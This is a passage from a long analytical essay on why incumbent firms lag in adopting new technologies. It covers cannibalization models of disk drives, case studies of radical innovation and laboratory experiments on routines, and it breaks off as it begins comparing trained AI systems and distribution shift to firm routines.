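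The model fits the history fairly well. At the peak, it has about ten entrants making 3.5-inch drives, which matches the data, and about five incumbents making both sizes, compared with seven in the data. An incumbent's chance of adopting rises to 37 percent in 1988, just as desktop demand takes off, then drops to 1 percent. By then a dozen firms were making the new drive, and a thirteenth would have earned too little to justify the cost.

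### What happens when incumbents ignore their old sales

Igami removed cannibalization from the model by splitting each incumbent into two firms. One sells old drives and decides each year only whether to stay in business, while the other decides whether to make new drives, regardless of the effect on sales of the old ones. He then compared the share of incumbents that had adopted by each year with the share of entrants that had, and averaged the difference over the first half of the period. He also ran simulations without preemption and with equal innovation costs.

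| Simulation | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Estimated model | 10.32 |
| Incumbents ignore cannibalization | 5.27 |
| Firms ignore their own effect on rivals, so nobody preempts | 16.45 |
| Incumbents and entrants have the same innovation cost | 51.73 |

Without cannibalization, the gap shrinks by 5.05 points, or 49 percent. The draft may give the wrong share, since its figure of 51 percent matches the part of the gap that remains (5.27/10.32), but the difference hardly matters. The published article's figure is somewhat higher, at 57 percent.

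The other 43 percent should not be attributed to inertia. The three causes do not add up to 100 percent, because preemption and the incumbents' lower costs both reduce the delay. Incumbents and entrants in the model also have different options. An incumbent can wait for years, while a potential entrant has to enter at once or disappear. A gap could therefore remain even if every firm calculated perfectly and incumbents had no old sales to lose.

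The size of the effect also depends on how the researcher removes cannibalization. Splitting the incumbents changes their incentives but also adds competitors. Igami also tried keeping the firms whole and assuming that old and new drives served separate markets, but the results then depended heavily on how he divided the buyers.

### Portable computers and the early years

The demand model may overstate cannibalization in the years that matter most. It is a simple logit, a standard model of choice in which a new product takes buyers from existing products in proportion to their market shares. If 80 of 100 buyers use 5.25-inch drives, a new drive that wins ten buyers takes eight of them from the 5.25-inch drive in the model. But if those ten buyers make portable computers that have no room for a 5.25-inch drive, the new drive takes no sales from it.

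By Christensen's dates, 3.5-inch drives did not have enough capacity for ordinary desktops until 1988. The gap that Igami explains is an average over roughly 1981 to 1989, so for most of that period the two drives may have competed less than his model implies.

He could reply that forward-looking managers in 1985 would also have counted the old sales they stood to lose in the 1990s. That's true, but rivals were going to take many of those sales anyway. As at Polaroid, the only sales that should count are the ones that waiting would have saved.

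### Were incumbents cheaper innovators?

The draft estimates the one-off cost of adopting the new drive at $1.99 billion for incumbents and $4.60 billion for entrants, before a yearly decline of about 6 percent. If old routines had made the new drive very hard to develop, the incumbents' costs should have been higher. Igami concluded from these estimates that the incumbents' delay was not due to innovation being harder for them, and suggested that much of what researchers had called organisational inertia might be cannibalization.

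However, the entrants' figure includes the cost of setting up a business, and an entrant can recover some of that cost by closing. The draft estimates the sell-off value at $4.00 billion, which leaves $0.60 billion as the cost of innovation itself. Igami accepts that, on this reading, entrants may have been better at innovating.

The ranking also depends on how heavily firms discount the future. He could not estimate this from the data, so he tried seven values and chose the one that makes a dollar next year worth 88 cents today. Here are four of the seven, with costs in billions of dollars.

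| Value today of a dollar next year | Sell-off value | Incumbents' cost | Entrants' cost | Entrants' cost minus sell-off value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 cents | 5.69 | 2.38 | 7.08 | 1.39 |
| 88 cents | 4.00 | 1.99 | 4.60 | 0.60 |
| 84 cents | 2.04 | 1.77 | 2.06 | 0.02 |
| 82 cents | 1.41 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 0.01 |

At 82 cents the ranking reverses, and entrants have lower costs even before the subtraction. After the subtraction, they have lower costs at all seven values. The 82-cent value also gives the best statistical fit to the firms' decisions, but it makes too many firms in the model close and too few adopt, so he preferred 88. The draft gives no standard errors, so readers can't tell how much of any difference is noise.

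The amounts are also hard to believe as sums of money. Rodime, which developed the first 3.5-inch drive, announced in 1991 that it would file for bankruptcy, and it is hard to imagine that a typical drive maker was worth $4 billion when it closed. Compaq helped start Conner with $30 million. The costs in the table are inferred rather than measured. They are the amounts that make the model's firms, which calculate their best option, as reluctant to move as the real firms were, so they also include anything else that made the real firms reluctant.

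### Routines and beliefs that look like costs

A routine that slows a firm down can enter this model only as a higher cost or as part of the random variation. Suppose an incumbent's managers would add the new drive in 40 percent of years if they considered it properly, but habit keeps it off the agenda and the firm adds it in only 10 percent. Because the model assumes that managers always consider the question, the estimation would raise the firm's innovation cost until its predicted chance of adopting fell to 10 percent. With everything else held fixed, the increase would be about $1.8 billion in the model's first year (ln(0.4/0.6) − ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.8).

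That is most of the $1.99 billion estimated for incumbents. The estimate could therefore reflect either an expensive change that managers weighed carefully or a cheap one that they seldom discussed. Comparing incumbents with entrants does not show which, because incumbents already had factories, suppliers and customers, so their costs should have been much lower anyway. Answering the question would require comparing incumbents with the same firms free of their old habits. Igami makes a similar point more mildly, noting that his estimates show only a net advantage, which could hide organisational problems.

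Outdated beliefs would also appear as costs. He assumes that every firm foresaw demand correctly, and argues that this should not distort the comparison between incumbents and entrants because both held the same beliefs. But Seagate and Conner plainly expected different sales from the 3.5-inch drive. He acknowledges in a footnote that firms could have held different beliefs about the new drives, but he lacked the data to study this.

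The 57 percent therefore depends on the assumption that managers weighed the loss of old sales, which the model does not test. It estimates how much sooner incumbents would have moved if they had stopped weighing that loss. If managers never weighed it, removing it would have changed nothing. A firm following Nelson and Winter's rule, which starts searching only when its returns fall, will also wait longer when its old product is more profitable, so an economist who saw its decisions could easily mistake the rule for concern about cannibalization.

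The record offers some evidence against that rule. About half of the incumbents never moved, even as the market for their drives collapsed. Under the rule, falling returns should have made them search for something better. In Igami's model they stayed out for a sensible reason, which is that the new market was already full. But they might also have searched and failed, or run out of money first. To choose between these explanations, a researcher could fit a model of rule-following firms to the same data and check whether it predicts the dates better than Igami's model does.

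The model is not much help in dating an adaptation lag either. Igami calculated that a monopolist would have introduced the 3.5-inch drive in 1986, about two years before Seagate shipped one. This is only weak support for the earlier estimate that Seagate lagged by a year or two, because he inferred the cost of innovating by assuming that nobody lagged. If incumbents did lag, their true costs were lower than his estimate, and the best date to introduce the drive may have been earlier than 1986.

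### Can Igami and Henderson both be right?

Henderson found that incumbents' research in photolithography was significantly less productive than entrants' when the innovation upset their existing ways of working. This is compatible with Igami's finding that incumbents innovate more cheaply, because research productivity is what a firm gets for each dollar it spends on research, while Igami's cost covers everything a firm needs to start selling the new product.

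Some invented figures, in millions of dollars, show how both can hold:

| | Research | Factory and sales force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Entrant | 10 | 50 | 60 |

The incumbent needs twice as much research to get the same product, so its research is half as productive. It still reaches the market for half the total cost, because it already has most of the factory and sales force. Igami's remark that entrants might be better at innovation itself is consistent with this.

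The two studies also treat the quality of the new product differently. In Igami's model, all 3.5-inch drives from a given year are equally good, and a firm counts as an adopter once it ships one. Kasper would have counted as a prompt adopter by that measure, so the method would miss the kind of failure that Henderson found. This probably matters less for disk drives, because Christensen found that the incumbents' 8-inch drives performed about as well as the entrants'.

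Cannibalization could have caused more delay in disk drives than in photolithography, because the new product was a greater threat to the old one. The 5.25-inch drive had almost vanished by 1998, whereas customers kept buying the older types of aligner.

The claim that a smaller drive was simply an easier kind of change is less convincing. Igami describes how each firm had to find the right configuration of components by trial and error before it could build an assembly line, which Henderson and Clark would call an architectural change. Incumbents in disk drives seem to have handled it better than Kasper or GCA did. This may be because the connections between parts were simpler, but neither study shows why.

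The disagreement is over how far Igami's suggestion about inertia applies. Cannibalization can make a firm start late or spend little, so it is a serious alternative explanation wherever the evidence for inertia consists of launch dates or budgets. It does not explain Henderson's result, in which a firm spends as much as its rivals but gets a worse machine. Her warning against testing the economic theory alone also applies to Igami's use of a single cost figure for all incumbents.

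Spending records for individual drive projects, like those Henderson had for aligners, would show whether incumbents developed the 3.5-inch drive cheaply. If they did, managers may still have delayed it either to protect sales of older drives or because nobody had put it on the agenda. These causes are hard to separate even with good records. Seagate, for example, cancelled a prototype after its executives weighed the project using a forecast that came from an old routine.

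## Comparisons across many incumbents, including survivors

Igami's disk-drive data included both the firms that adapted and those that didn't. Most accounts of incumbent failure cover one or a few firms, usually chosen because they failed, so they can't show how often incumbents fail or whether the survivors behaved differently.

### Why failures alone mislead

Suppose a historian examines 50 incumbents that failed after a discontinuity and finds that 40 had rigid routines and 10 had flexible ones. It is tempting to conclude that rigid routines are dangerous. But the same 50 failures could have come from any of these invented industries:

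| | Rigid firms that failed | Rigid firms that survived | Flexible firms that failed | Flexible firms that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry A | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Industry B | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Industry C | 40 | 360 | 10 | 10 |

In industry A, half of the rigid firms failed and so did half of the flexible ones, so routines made no difference. Rigid firms make up 80 percent of the failures there only because they make up 80 percent of the industry. In B, 80 percent of rigid firms failed, compared with 20 percent of flexible ones. In C, only 10 percent of rigid firms failed, compared with 50 percent of flexible ones, so rigid firms were safer. The overall failure rate is 50 percent in A and B but about 12 percent in C. Rigid firms make up 80 percent of the failures in all three industries, so the historian can't tell which industry the failures came from without counting the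 survivors.

Histories also over-represent technologies that succeeded. If an incumbent ignores ten new technologies and only one takes over the market, it was right nine times but will appear in the literature for its one mistake. Equipment makers that ignored x-ray lithography in the 1980s saved a lot of money, but decisions like that make less interesting case studies.

### Who introduces radical innovations

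Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, tested the common belief that incumbents rarely introduce radical innovations. They objected that the evidence for this belief came from case studies of specialised products, such as photolithographic aligners, and from a few larger studies of industries chosen for convenience.

Chandy and Tellis began their own sample with 49 categories of consumer durables and office products that each sold more than a million units in 1994. From books and periodicals, they identified 93 significant innovations in these categories since 1850 and found reliable information on 64. Three experts rated each innovation on two nine-point scales, one for how far its core technology differed from the previous generation's and one for how much more it offered customers. Fifty-three innovations averaged at least 5 on both scales and counted as radical. For each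 of these, Chandy and Tellis checked whether the first firm to sell it had also been selling the previous generation. They relied on sources written close to the time, so a firm that later closed would still appear.

Incumbents introduced 47 percent of the radical innovations overall, but their share rose from 27 percent before the Second World War to 74 percent after it. These percentages imply 8 of 30 innovations in the earlier period and 17 of 23 in the later one. The numbers are small, but a change that large is unlikely to be chance.

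Chandy and Tellis provide good evidence that incumbents can produce radical innovations. Their evidence about how incumbents usually fare is much weaker, because they counted only the first firm to sell each product. If one of a market's ten incumbents is first, the innovation counts as an incumbent's, even if the other nine never respond and go out of business.

Quartz watches show how this can happen. Hattori-Seiko, a leading maker of mechanical watches, introduced the first quartz watch with hands in 1969, and Hamilton, another incumbent, introduced the first digital one. A third incumbent, the Swiss group Société Suisse pour l'Industrie Horlogère, adopted quartz only after its market position had weakened considerably. A count of first sellers includes Seiko and Hamilton but not the Swiss group.

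The count can also make incumbents look worse than they were, because an incumbent that let an entrant go first could often have followed before most customers were ready to buy. Chandy and Tellis cite earlier research by Golder and Tellis, which found that new products took an average of 17.7 years to take off if they were introduced before the Second World War and 5.8 years if they were introduced later.

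The sample has other weaknesses. A category had to sell a million units in 1994 to qualify, so the sample omits radical products that never found a large market, whether incumbents or entrants introduced them. Six innovations had no earlier product to replace, so Chandy and Tellis treated the earlier service as the previous generation. The telephone answering machine, for example, replaced human answering services, which were unlikely ever to design electronics. Such cases count in favour of entrants almost by definition.

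### Large incumbents and independent divisions

Hannan and Freeman's theory implies that large organisations find it hardest to change. The figures in Chandy and Tellis don't fit this very well.

| Share of the 53 radical innovations | Small and medium firms | Large firms (over 2,500 employees) |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 42% | 11% |
| Incumbents | 17% | 30% |

Large incumbents introduced more radical innovations than smaller incumbents did. To know whether a typical large incumbent was also more likely to innovate, we would need the number of firms of each size that could have made the product. Chandy and Tellis point out that firms with 2,500 or more employees were never more than 0.25 percent of American manufacturers, so large firms introduced far more than their share of the innovations. But most manufacturers would never have considered making a watch or a copier, so this comparison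 overstates how much more likely large firms were to innovate.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation* describes similar results from a working paper by J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul. They found that incumbents were more likely than their smaller peers to pursue new technological opportunities, and more likely to succeed. Because those peers were smaller, it is also hard to separate the effect of being established from the effect of being large.

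Chandy and Tellis suggest that large incumbents improved after the war because many of them split into divisions that had their own budgets and were responsible for their own profits. A division that sold none of the old product had no sales of it to protect and no procedures built around making it. Seiko's first quartz watch came out of a contest between two divisions, each with its own research, design and factories.

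They present this as a possibility and did not measure it. If it is right, both cannibalization and fixed routines affect the division more than the company. Senior managers could then avoid both problems by giving the new product to people who had never worked on the old one. If a division staffed this way succeeded, it would be hard to tell which of the two problems it had solved.

### Skills, assets and survival with worse products

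Tushman and Anderson's 1986 study found that existing firms generally introduced competence-enhancing discontinuities, while new firms generally introduced competence-destroying ones. We would expect this pattern if old skills hold incumbents back. But incumbents may survive a change that destroys their skills, because customers may have other reasons to stay.

*Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) follows makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990, through three generations of radical change. Incumbents failed after some of these changes and survived others. Too little spending on research does not explain the difference, since some incumbents invested a good deal and still built inferior versions of the new machine. Tripsas attributes much of the difference in their fortunes to complementary assets. An example from another industry is the service reputation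 that helped GE in CAT scanners.

In typesetting, one example is a library of typefaces. Suppose an entrant's machine would save a print shop $10,000 more than the incumbent's new machine would, but the shop's pages depend on the incumbent's typefaces, which would cost $15,000 to replace. The shop will sensibly buy the incumbent's machine, even though it is worse. If the incumbent's next model is as good as the entrant's, the incumbent may never lose this customer.

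This makes adaptation lag hard to measure. The incumbent in the example could have been years late in learning the new technology, because of the same kind of habits that hurt Kasper, and still have survived. A count of survivors therefore shows how often lag was fatal, which may be much less often than it occurred. A study needs to include survivors, but it can't count them all as firms that adapted well.

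Rothaermel and Hill tested a more general version of this idea with data from several industries over 26 years. They distinguished specialized assets from generic ones, such as ordinary shops, that any newcomer can use. They expected an incumbent industry's performance to fall after a competence-destroying change if generic assets were enough to sell the new technology, and to rise if selling it required specialized ones. They also expected an incumbent's research ability to help it more in the second case. Their results broadly supported both predictions.

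Pharmaceutical companies are the obvious example of incumbents with specialized assets. Biotechnology changed how scientists discover drugs, but a new drug still needed clinical trials, regulatory approval and a sales force that doctors knew. Rothaermel studied 889 alliances between established drug companies and new biotechnology firms. Incumbents that formed more alliances with providers of the new technology also developed more new products. This may be partly because the best drug companies attracted the most partners. Even so, the alliances show that an incumbent can adapt without rebuilding its own laboratories. A historian who looked only at those laboratories might see a lag in a company that had bought the technology it needed.

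A discontinuity can also have the opposite effect, reducing the value of a firm's assets while leaving its skills useful. Cable and satellite television took away much of the value of the American broadcast networks' old means of reaching an audience, but the networks still knew how to run a television channel. If a firm in that position declines, old engineering routines are an unlikely cause.

### Newspapers that spent money and kept their procedures

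In a 2005 article, Clark Gilbert applied his distinction between resource rigidity and routine rigidity to newspapers going online. A newspaper with resource rigidity spends almost nothing on its website. One with routine rigidity may spend heavily but run the site like the printed paper, for instance by posting the morning's articles once a day and having the print sales staff sell the advertising.

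According to ESCP, Gilbert concluded that seeing the change as a threat was both necessary and sufficient for managers to overcome resource rigidity, but that it made routine rigidity worse. The recommended solution was a separate unit whose managers could treat the internet as an opportunity, while the parent company's managers, who saw it as a threat, funded the unit.

This result helps reconcile two theories that seem to conflict. In prospect theory, people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain, so a threatened firm should be bold. In threat rigidity theory, people under threat tighten control and fall back on what they know. Both can be right if a threat makes a firm bolder in its budget but more rigid in its daily work. GCA's response to Nikon looks similar, since the company acted once it recognised the danger but kept its departments organised around the old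 machine.

Gilbert compared a few cases, and the findings have held up only in part. König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021), in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, tried to replicate them with records covering many years from German book retailers and European telecommunications companies, and found important anomalies. FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*.

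König and colleagues concluded that "threat" combines two separate judgements. One is whether managers expect to gain or lose from the change, and the other is how much control they think they have over it. This led them to revise Gilbert's theory in several ways:

- The prospect of a loss releases money only when managers feel a moderate amount of control. Presumably they see no point in spending if they feel helpless, and no urgency if they feel secure.
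- The prospect of a gain can also release money, provided managers think the change matters to them and strongly believe they can control it. A sense of threat is therefore not necessary, as Gilbert had thought.
- If managers expect a loss and feel little control, they may hold back money, and the shortage of money can then make routines more rigid.
- A separate unit helps partly because its staff develop an identity of their own, which makes them feel that they have something to gain and are in control.

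If a firm spends little on a new technology and its procedures stay the same, the small budget may be the reason. Unchanged procedures are clearer evidence of inertia at a firm like GCA, which spent heavily.

It is also unclear whether the managers in this study made mistakes. A bookseller who feels unable to control the growth of online retailing may be right, in which case spending little is a reasoned choice. To show that his belief was outdated, a researcher would need evidence that he had more control than he thought. König and colleagues also developed the revised theory from the same cases that had contradicted the old one, so it still needs to be tested on other industries.

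### Quality certificates and exploratory patents

Routines are difficult to measure because they seldom leave a dated record. ISO 9000 certificates are an exception, because they show when a company was certified as having standard procedures and following them. In *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002), Mary Benner and Michael Tushman compared these certificates with patents in the photography and paint industries over twenty years. Photography was moving from film to digital technology during this period, while paint makers were mainly cutting costs and reducing the solvents in their products.

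They counted a patent as more exploratory the less it drew on knowledge the firm had used in earlier patents. For example, if a patent drew on ten earlier inventions and the firm had already used eight of them, it would be 80 percent familiar. A patent with no familiar sources was entirely exploratory.

Knowledge at Wharton, a magazine of the business school where Benner taught, reports that as photography firms obtained more certificates, the number of their patents based entirely on new knowledge fell significantly. The effect in paint was similar but weaker. In photography, even moderately exploratory patents, with up to nearly 40 percent familiar knowledge, were replaced by patents that were at least 80 percent familiar, so the decline extended beyond a few unusual projects far from the firm's business.

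This matches March's argument that exploitation tends to crowd out exploration, and it has the advantage over the case histories of not relying on anyone's memory. But it is hard to tell what caused what. A company that had decided to compete on cost might both seek certificates and cut its riskier research, in which case the certificates would reflect a deliberate strategy and have little effect of their own. Patents also show what a firm was searching for, not whether it brought a new product to market in time.

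Benner and Tushman speculated that Polaroid's and Kodak's slow response to digital photography was connected with this kind of inertia. Inertia may have slowed some projects, but both companies spent heavily on digital technology and had working cameras early, so a lack of exploratory research can't have been their main problem.

Concentrating on the old technology can also be a sensible response to a threat. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* argues that incumbents respond rationally, actively and innovatively, contrary to the usual view that they cling to a doomed technology. If an improvement to an old product costs $5 million and preserves $3 million a year of profit for four years, the firm gains $7 million, ignoring interest, even if the product is certain to disappear in the fifth year. A burst of patents in the old technology could reflect many such decisions. It would show adaptation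 lag only if the work took money or engineers away from something that would have earned more.

### When incumbents respond differently to the same change

At most discontinuities, some incumbents survive, so neither a new technology nor incumbency is enough to explain failure. An explanation has to identify something that differed between the firms that responded well and the ones that didn't.

Reasoned delay can explain many such differences because the same change gives firms different incentives. Christensen argued that the internet suited the existing business of catalogue retailers and discount brokers but disrupted department stores and full-service brokers. A catalogue company that moved online quickly was not necessarily better managed than a department store that hesitated. The explanation is weaker for firms that had similar profits at stake, similar assets and the same information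 but still behaved differently. Seiko and the Swiss watch group might be such a pair, but confirming this would require comparing their costs and forecasts.

If fixed routines are the cause, firms with different procedures should respond differently. The photography patents and Seiko's use of competing divisions both fit this prediction. But companies choose their own procedures, so whatever led a firm to adopt flexible ones may also have helped it in other ways. And if incumbents vary this much, we can conclude little about incumbents in general from one company's routines.

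If outdated beliefs explain how incumbents respond, firms with similar incentives and procedures should act differently when their managers expect different things. The work of König and colleagues supports this to some extent, because perceptions of gain and control were associated with different responses. It is less clear how many of those perceptions were out of date.

Some variation needs no explanation of this kind, because some sound decisions look like blunders afterwards, as the gauge maker's could have. A historian who studied only the unlucky firms would probably find a rigid routine or mistaken belief in each, as one could in almost any large company. Comparing what firms decided, and what they knew at the time, is therefore better than comparing only which ones survived.

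Researchers could ask car makers now, before the outcome is known, what they expect from electric cars, how much they are spending and what evidence would change their plans, then compare the answers with what the firms later do. This would remove most of the hindsight, but the firms would still have chosen their own routines, since researchers cannot assign routines at random.

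## Laboratory experiments on habits and routines

A slow incumbent usually has old profits to protect as well as old procedures. In a laboratory, an experimenter can teach a procedure to only one of two groups, then give both the same new task for the same reward. Neither group has an old business to lose, so if the trained group does worse, cannibalization can't be the reason.

### The water-jar problems

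The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the best-known experiments of this kind in 1942. He asked people how to measure out a given amount of water using three jars. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* lists nine of these problems, including the following three (all amounts are in quarts).

| | Jar A | Jar B | Jar C | Amount wanted | B − A − 2C gives | Shorter solution |
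|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training problem | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Test problem | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| Last problem | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |

A person solves the training problem by filling jar B and pouring off enough to fill jar A once and jar C twice, which leaves 100 quarts. The same method solves five problems in a row. It also solves the test problem, but filling jar A and pouring off enough to fill jar C is much simpler.

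In the figures usually quoted from Luchins's study, 83 percent of the trained people used the long formula on problems that had a shorter solution. On the last problem, where the formula gives the wrong answer, 64 percent of the trained people failed, compared with 5 percent of people without the training. Psychologists use the term "Einstellung effect" for this persistence with a practised method when a better one is available.

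The 83 percent is weaker evidence of a mistake than it looks, because searching for a shortcut takes time. Suppose the formula takes 20 seconds, a short solution takes 10, and checking for one takes 5 whether or not it exists. If one problem in ten has a short solution, a person who always checks needs 24 seconds on average (5 + 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10), while a person who never checks needs 20. Checking saves time only if more than half of the problems have a short solution, and after five problems without one, people had little reason to expect that. But the time needed to check does not justify failing the last problem, where the formula does not work at all.

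Some later experimenters also told participants explicitly what to aim for. In *Mind the Trap*, participants were told to use the simplest and shortest solution, but the formula they had been trained to use still interfered, although less so after they had practised mindfulness.

### Warnings and practice

When Luchins warned some people, "Don't be blind," more than half of them found the short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). Many people were therefore able to see the better method but, like Kasper's engineers, had not looked for it.

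Other remedies gave mixed results. In a 1950 paper, part of which Psychology Software Tools reproduces, Luchins and Edith Luchins wrote that most attempts to prevent or weaken the effect had been ineffective. Giving people real jars and liquid had not helped much. *Einstellung defused* describes two later experiments in which the effect weakened when people used real jars at a sink.

More practice also makes people less flexible. Crooks and McNeil gave people 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 training problems and found that flexibility fell roughly linearly with the number solved, although Luchins had the impression that extra practice made no difference. The result fits the idea that a long quiet period makes an organisation slower to change, but forty puzzles are a very short history compared with a firm's.

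Some practised procedures are less persistent. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people adapted routine procedures to changed circumstances quite readily. The tasks differed from Luchins's, so the results don't contradict his, but they show that practice alone is not enough to make people rigid.

### A card game for two players

An organisation's routines involve several people, so Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan designed a card game for two. They reported their results in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994).

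The game, Target the Two, uses the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts and of clubs. Each of the two players holds one card, and the other four lie on the table, two face up and two face down. One of the face-up positions is the target, and a hand ends when the 2 of hearts reaches it. The players take turns, either swapping their card for one on the table or passing. One player may swap with the target only if the two cards match in colour, and the other only if they match in number. The players work together but may not talk. Each pair starts a hand with a sum of money and loses a fixed amount for every move.

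Pairs soon began to repeat themselves. The median pair solved more than a quarter of its hands with one particular sequence of moves, and pairs that used this sequence more often tended to need more moves. Cohen and Bacdayan also tested pairs after a delay and after changes to the task. They concluded that each player stores their part of the routine in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, which works fairly automatically and is hard to put into words.

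Neither player in the pair knows the whole routine or can fully describe even half of it. If this is also true of firms, it helps explain why managers who are free to change a routine may not do so. They would first have to find out what the routine is.

### Pairs with different training

Egidi and Narduzzo, in *The emergence of path-dependent behaviors in cooperative contexts* (1997), used the same game to teach different routines to different groups. When the 4 of clubs is in the target, a pair can get the 2 of hearts there in two ways:

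- Clubs route: the colour player puts the 2 of clubs in the target, then the number player swaps it for the 2 of hearts.
- Hearts route: the number player puts the 4 of hearts in the target, then the colour player swaps it for the 2 of hearts.

The better route depends on the deal. If the colour player starts with the 2 of clubs and the number player with the 2 of hearts, the clubs route takes two moves. The hearts route takes at least five, because the number player first has to give up the 2 of hearts and pick up the 4. Each route is better in 54 of the 120 possible deals in which the pair has this choice, and neither is better in the other 12.

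Sixty pairs took part. One group began with hands that favoured the clubs route, and the other with hands that favoured the hearts route. Both groups then played the same 27 random hands for the same pay. The groups kept using different routes, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. On some deals, almost all the pairs trained on the clubs route used it, while most of the other group used the hearts route.

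Egidi and Narduzzo sorted 58 of the pairs by how they played these 27 hands.

| How the pair played | Pairs | Clubs route used | Moves per hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept to the clubs route | 12 | 92% | 6.1 |
| Kept to the hearts route | 15 | 14% | 6.0 |
| Used both routes and coordinated well | 11 | 42% | 6.2 |
| One player kept offering the other useful cards | 12 | 60% | 6.6 |
| Coordinated poorly | 8 | 24% | 6.1 |

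All 27 pairs in the first two rows kept to the route they had learned in training. *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* (Egidi, 1995) describes an earlier experiment in which the opening hands did not favour one route as this training did, and only a few pairs used a single route throughout. The training therefore probably caused much of the persistence.

It is harder to show that the persistence was a mistake. The pairs that kept to one route used more moves than necessary on some hands, but over all 27 hands they did about as well as the pairs that used both routes. Egidi and Narduzzo explain that a partner can easily misread a move when two routes are possible, and that a fixed route avoids this confusion.

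These pairs were in a position like that of a firm on one of Levinthal's local peaks. A pair that knew both routes perfectly and never misread a move would have done better than any of these groups, but learning to play that way might have meant playing badly for a while. With only 27 hands left, that might not have been worthwhile. The experiment is therefore good evidence that history affects which routine a group uses, but weak evidence of adaptation lag.

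### Playing alone for a prize

A pair might also persist with a routine because neither player can switch without the other. In *Target-the-Two*, Attanasi, Egidi and Manzoni (2022) ruled out this explanation by having one person play both roles. They recruited 480 people at a music festival in southern Italy and had them play in groups of 20. The best player in each group won 50 euros.

Each person had 25 minutes to play up to 32 hands. The same route was best in the first 16 hands, while the later hands were random. Attanasi and colleagues counted people as persistent if they used the trained route in at least 75 percent of the later hands they completed. About 27 percent of those who reached the later hands were persistent, so some people keep using a trained route even without a partner, though most in this experiment did not.

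Many of the others had never learned the route properly in the first place. Only 46 people used it in at least 75 percent of the training hands, which was the definition of an expert. The published shares of expert and inexpert players who persisted or switched add up to 114 percent, apparently because three of the four shares use a total of 232 people instead of 332. The correct counts follow from the other figures in the article:

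| | Persisted | Switched between routes | Share who persisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 26 | 20 | 57% |
| Others | 62 | 224 | 22% |

People who had learned the routine well were therefore much more likely to persist with it. Personality may explain part of this difference, since someone who likes to repeat a method would tend to be classed as both expert and persistent.

Experts lost little by persisting. Those who persisted used 6.16 moves a hand and those who switched used 5.88, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The persistent experts were also faster, taking 28 seconds a hand instead of 37. But speed did little to help them win the prize, which went to whoever completed the most hands, with ties broken by the number of moves. Eighteen of the 20 experts who switched completed all 32 hands anyway, so saving moves would usually have helped more than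 saving time. The persistent experts seem to have given up a small chance of winning in return for less effort, which some of them may have thought was a fair exchange.

### Pay, new roles and new people

Incentives affect how routinely people play. Garapin and Hollard (1999), in *Routines and incentives in group tasks*, gave pairs the same sequence of hands but paid some for using few moves and others for finishing quickly. Pairs paid for speed tended to play more routinely. They took less time but did not use fewer moves. Routines are therefore partly a response to what people are paid for, even when no old product is at stake. A firm that rewards its engineers for meeting deadlines may unintentionally encourage routines, and an economist who saw only the late product launch could not tell that incentives had contributed to it.

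Wollersheim and Heimeriks, in *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities* (2016), made a bigger change to the game. After training, they swapped the two players' roles and chose a new goal card, then measured how many hands and moves each pair needed to adjust. The pairs that adapted well used more suitable sequences of moves and deliberated more before acting. Deliberating more may have helped them adapt, or better players may also have deliberated more.

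There is much less experimental evidence about turnover. *Dynamics of Performing and Remembering Organizational Routines* uses a computer simulation to study the loss of staff, and its results depend on what its designers assume about memory. If, as Cohen and Bacdayan conclude, each player in a real group remembers only one part of a routine, a newcomer arrives without the old habits, but the remaining partner still has them and may pass them on. Replacing a whole team should then work better than replacing one member.

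### Stakes, feedback and looking ahead

These experiments show that people and small groups can persist with a practised method even when they have no existing profit to protect. So a researcher who finds a slow incumbent can't assume that cannibalization is the cause. But the experiments don't show how much of any firm's delay came from habit, and persisting did the players little harm in the card games.

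The rewards were also small. A festival-goer with an average chance of winning could expect 2.50 euros, which gave little reason to think hard. Managers deciding whether to spend 30 million dollars have more reason to look for alternatives. Higher stakes may not always help, however, since the threatened newspapers in Clark Gilbert's study became more rigid in their procedures.

Firms practise their routines for years, while these participants practised for minutes. *Unconditional Perseveration of the Short-Term Mental Set in Chunk Decomposition* distinguishes persistence that comes from long expertise from persistence that comes from brief practice, so results about one may not apply to the other. Feedback also differs. The card players learned how many moves they had used but not how many the other route would have taken, so they lacked the comparison they needed, as a firm in a competency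 trap does. Real firms often get that comparison from a rival's product, though Kasper misread the one it got from Canon.

Finally, the experimenters hid the coming change, and no participant had the job of watching for one. Alves, Vastola and colleagues, in *Linking Thought to Action in Dynamic Capabilities*, came closer to a firm's situation by recruiting executives. They prompted the executives to think either intuitively or reflectively, then studied how they adapted a routine after a sudden change. But executives in such an experiment can change the routine as soon as they see a better one, whereas Polaroid's digital imaging group needed senior managers' approval.

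## What the firm cases predict about trained AI systems, and what tests show

AI systems allow an even cleaner comparison than laboratory experiments with people, because a researcher can copy a trained system exactly and expose only one copy to the old conditions.

A trained system is an AI model whose behaviour comes from optimisation on past data or tasks. A language model, for instance, contains billions of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve its predictions of the training text. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a game or simulation, and training makes rewarded actions more likely.

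### How far training resembles a routine

Training strengthens whatever produced good results, even if nobody knows why it did, much as profitable routines spread in Nelson and Winter's model. The trained system therefore fits the conditions of its training period. When it now meets different conditions, researchers call the difference a distribution shift, which corresponds to a discontinuity for a firm.

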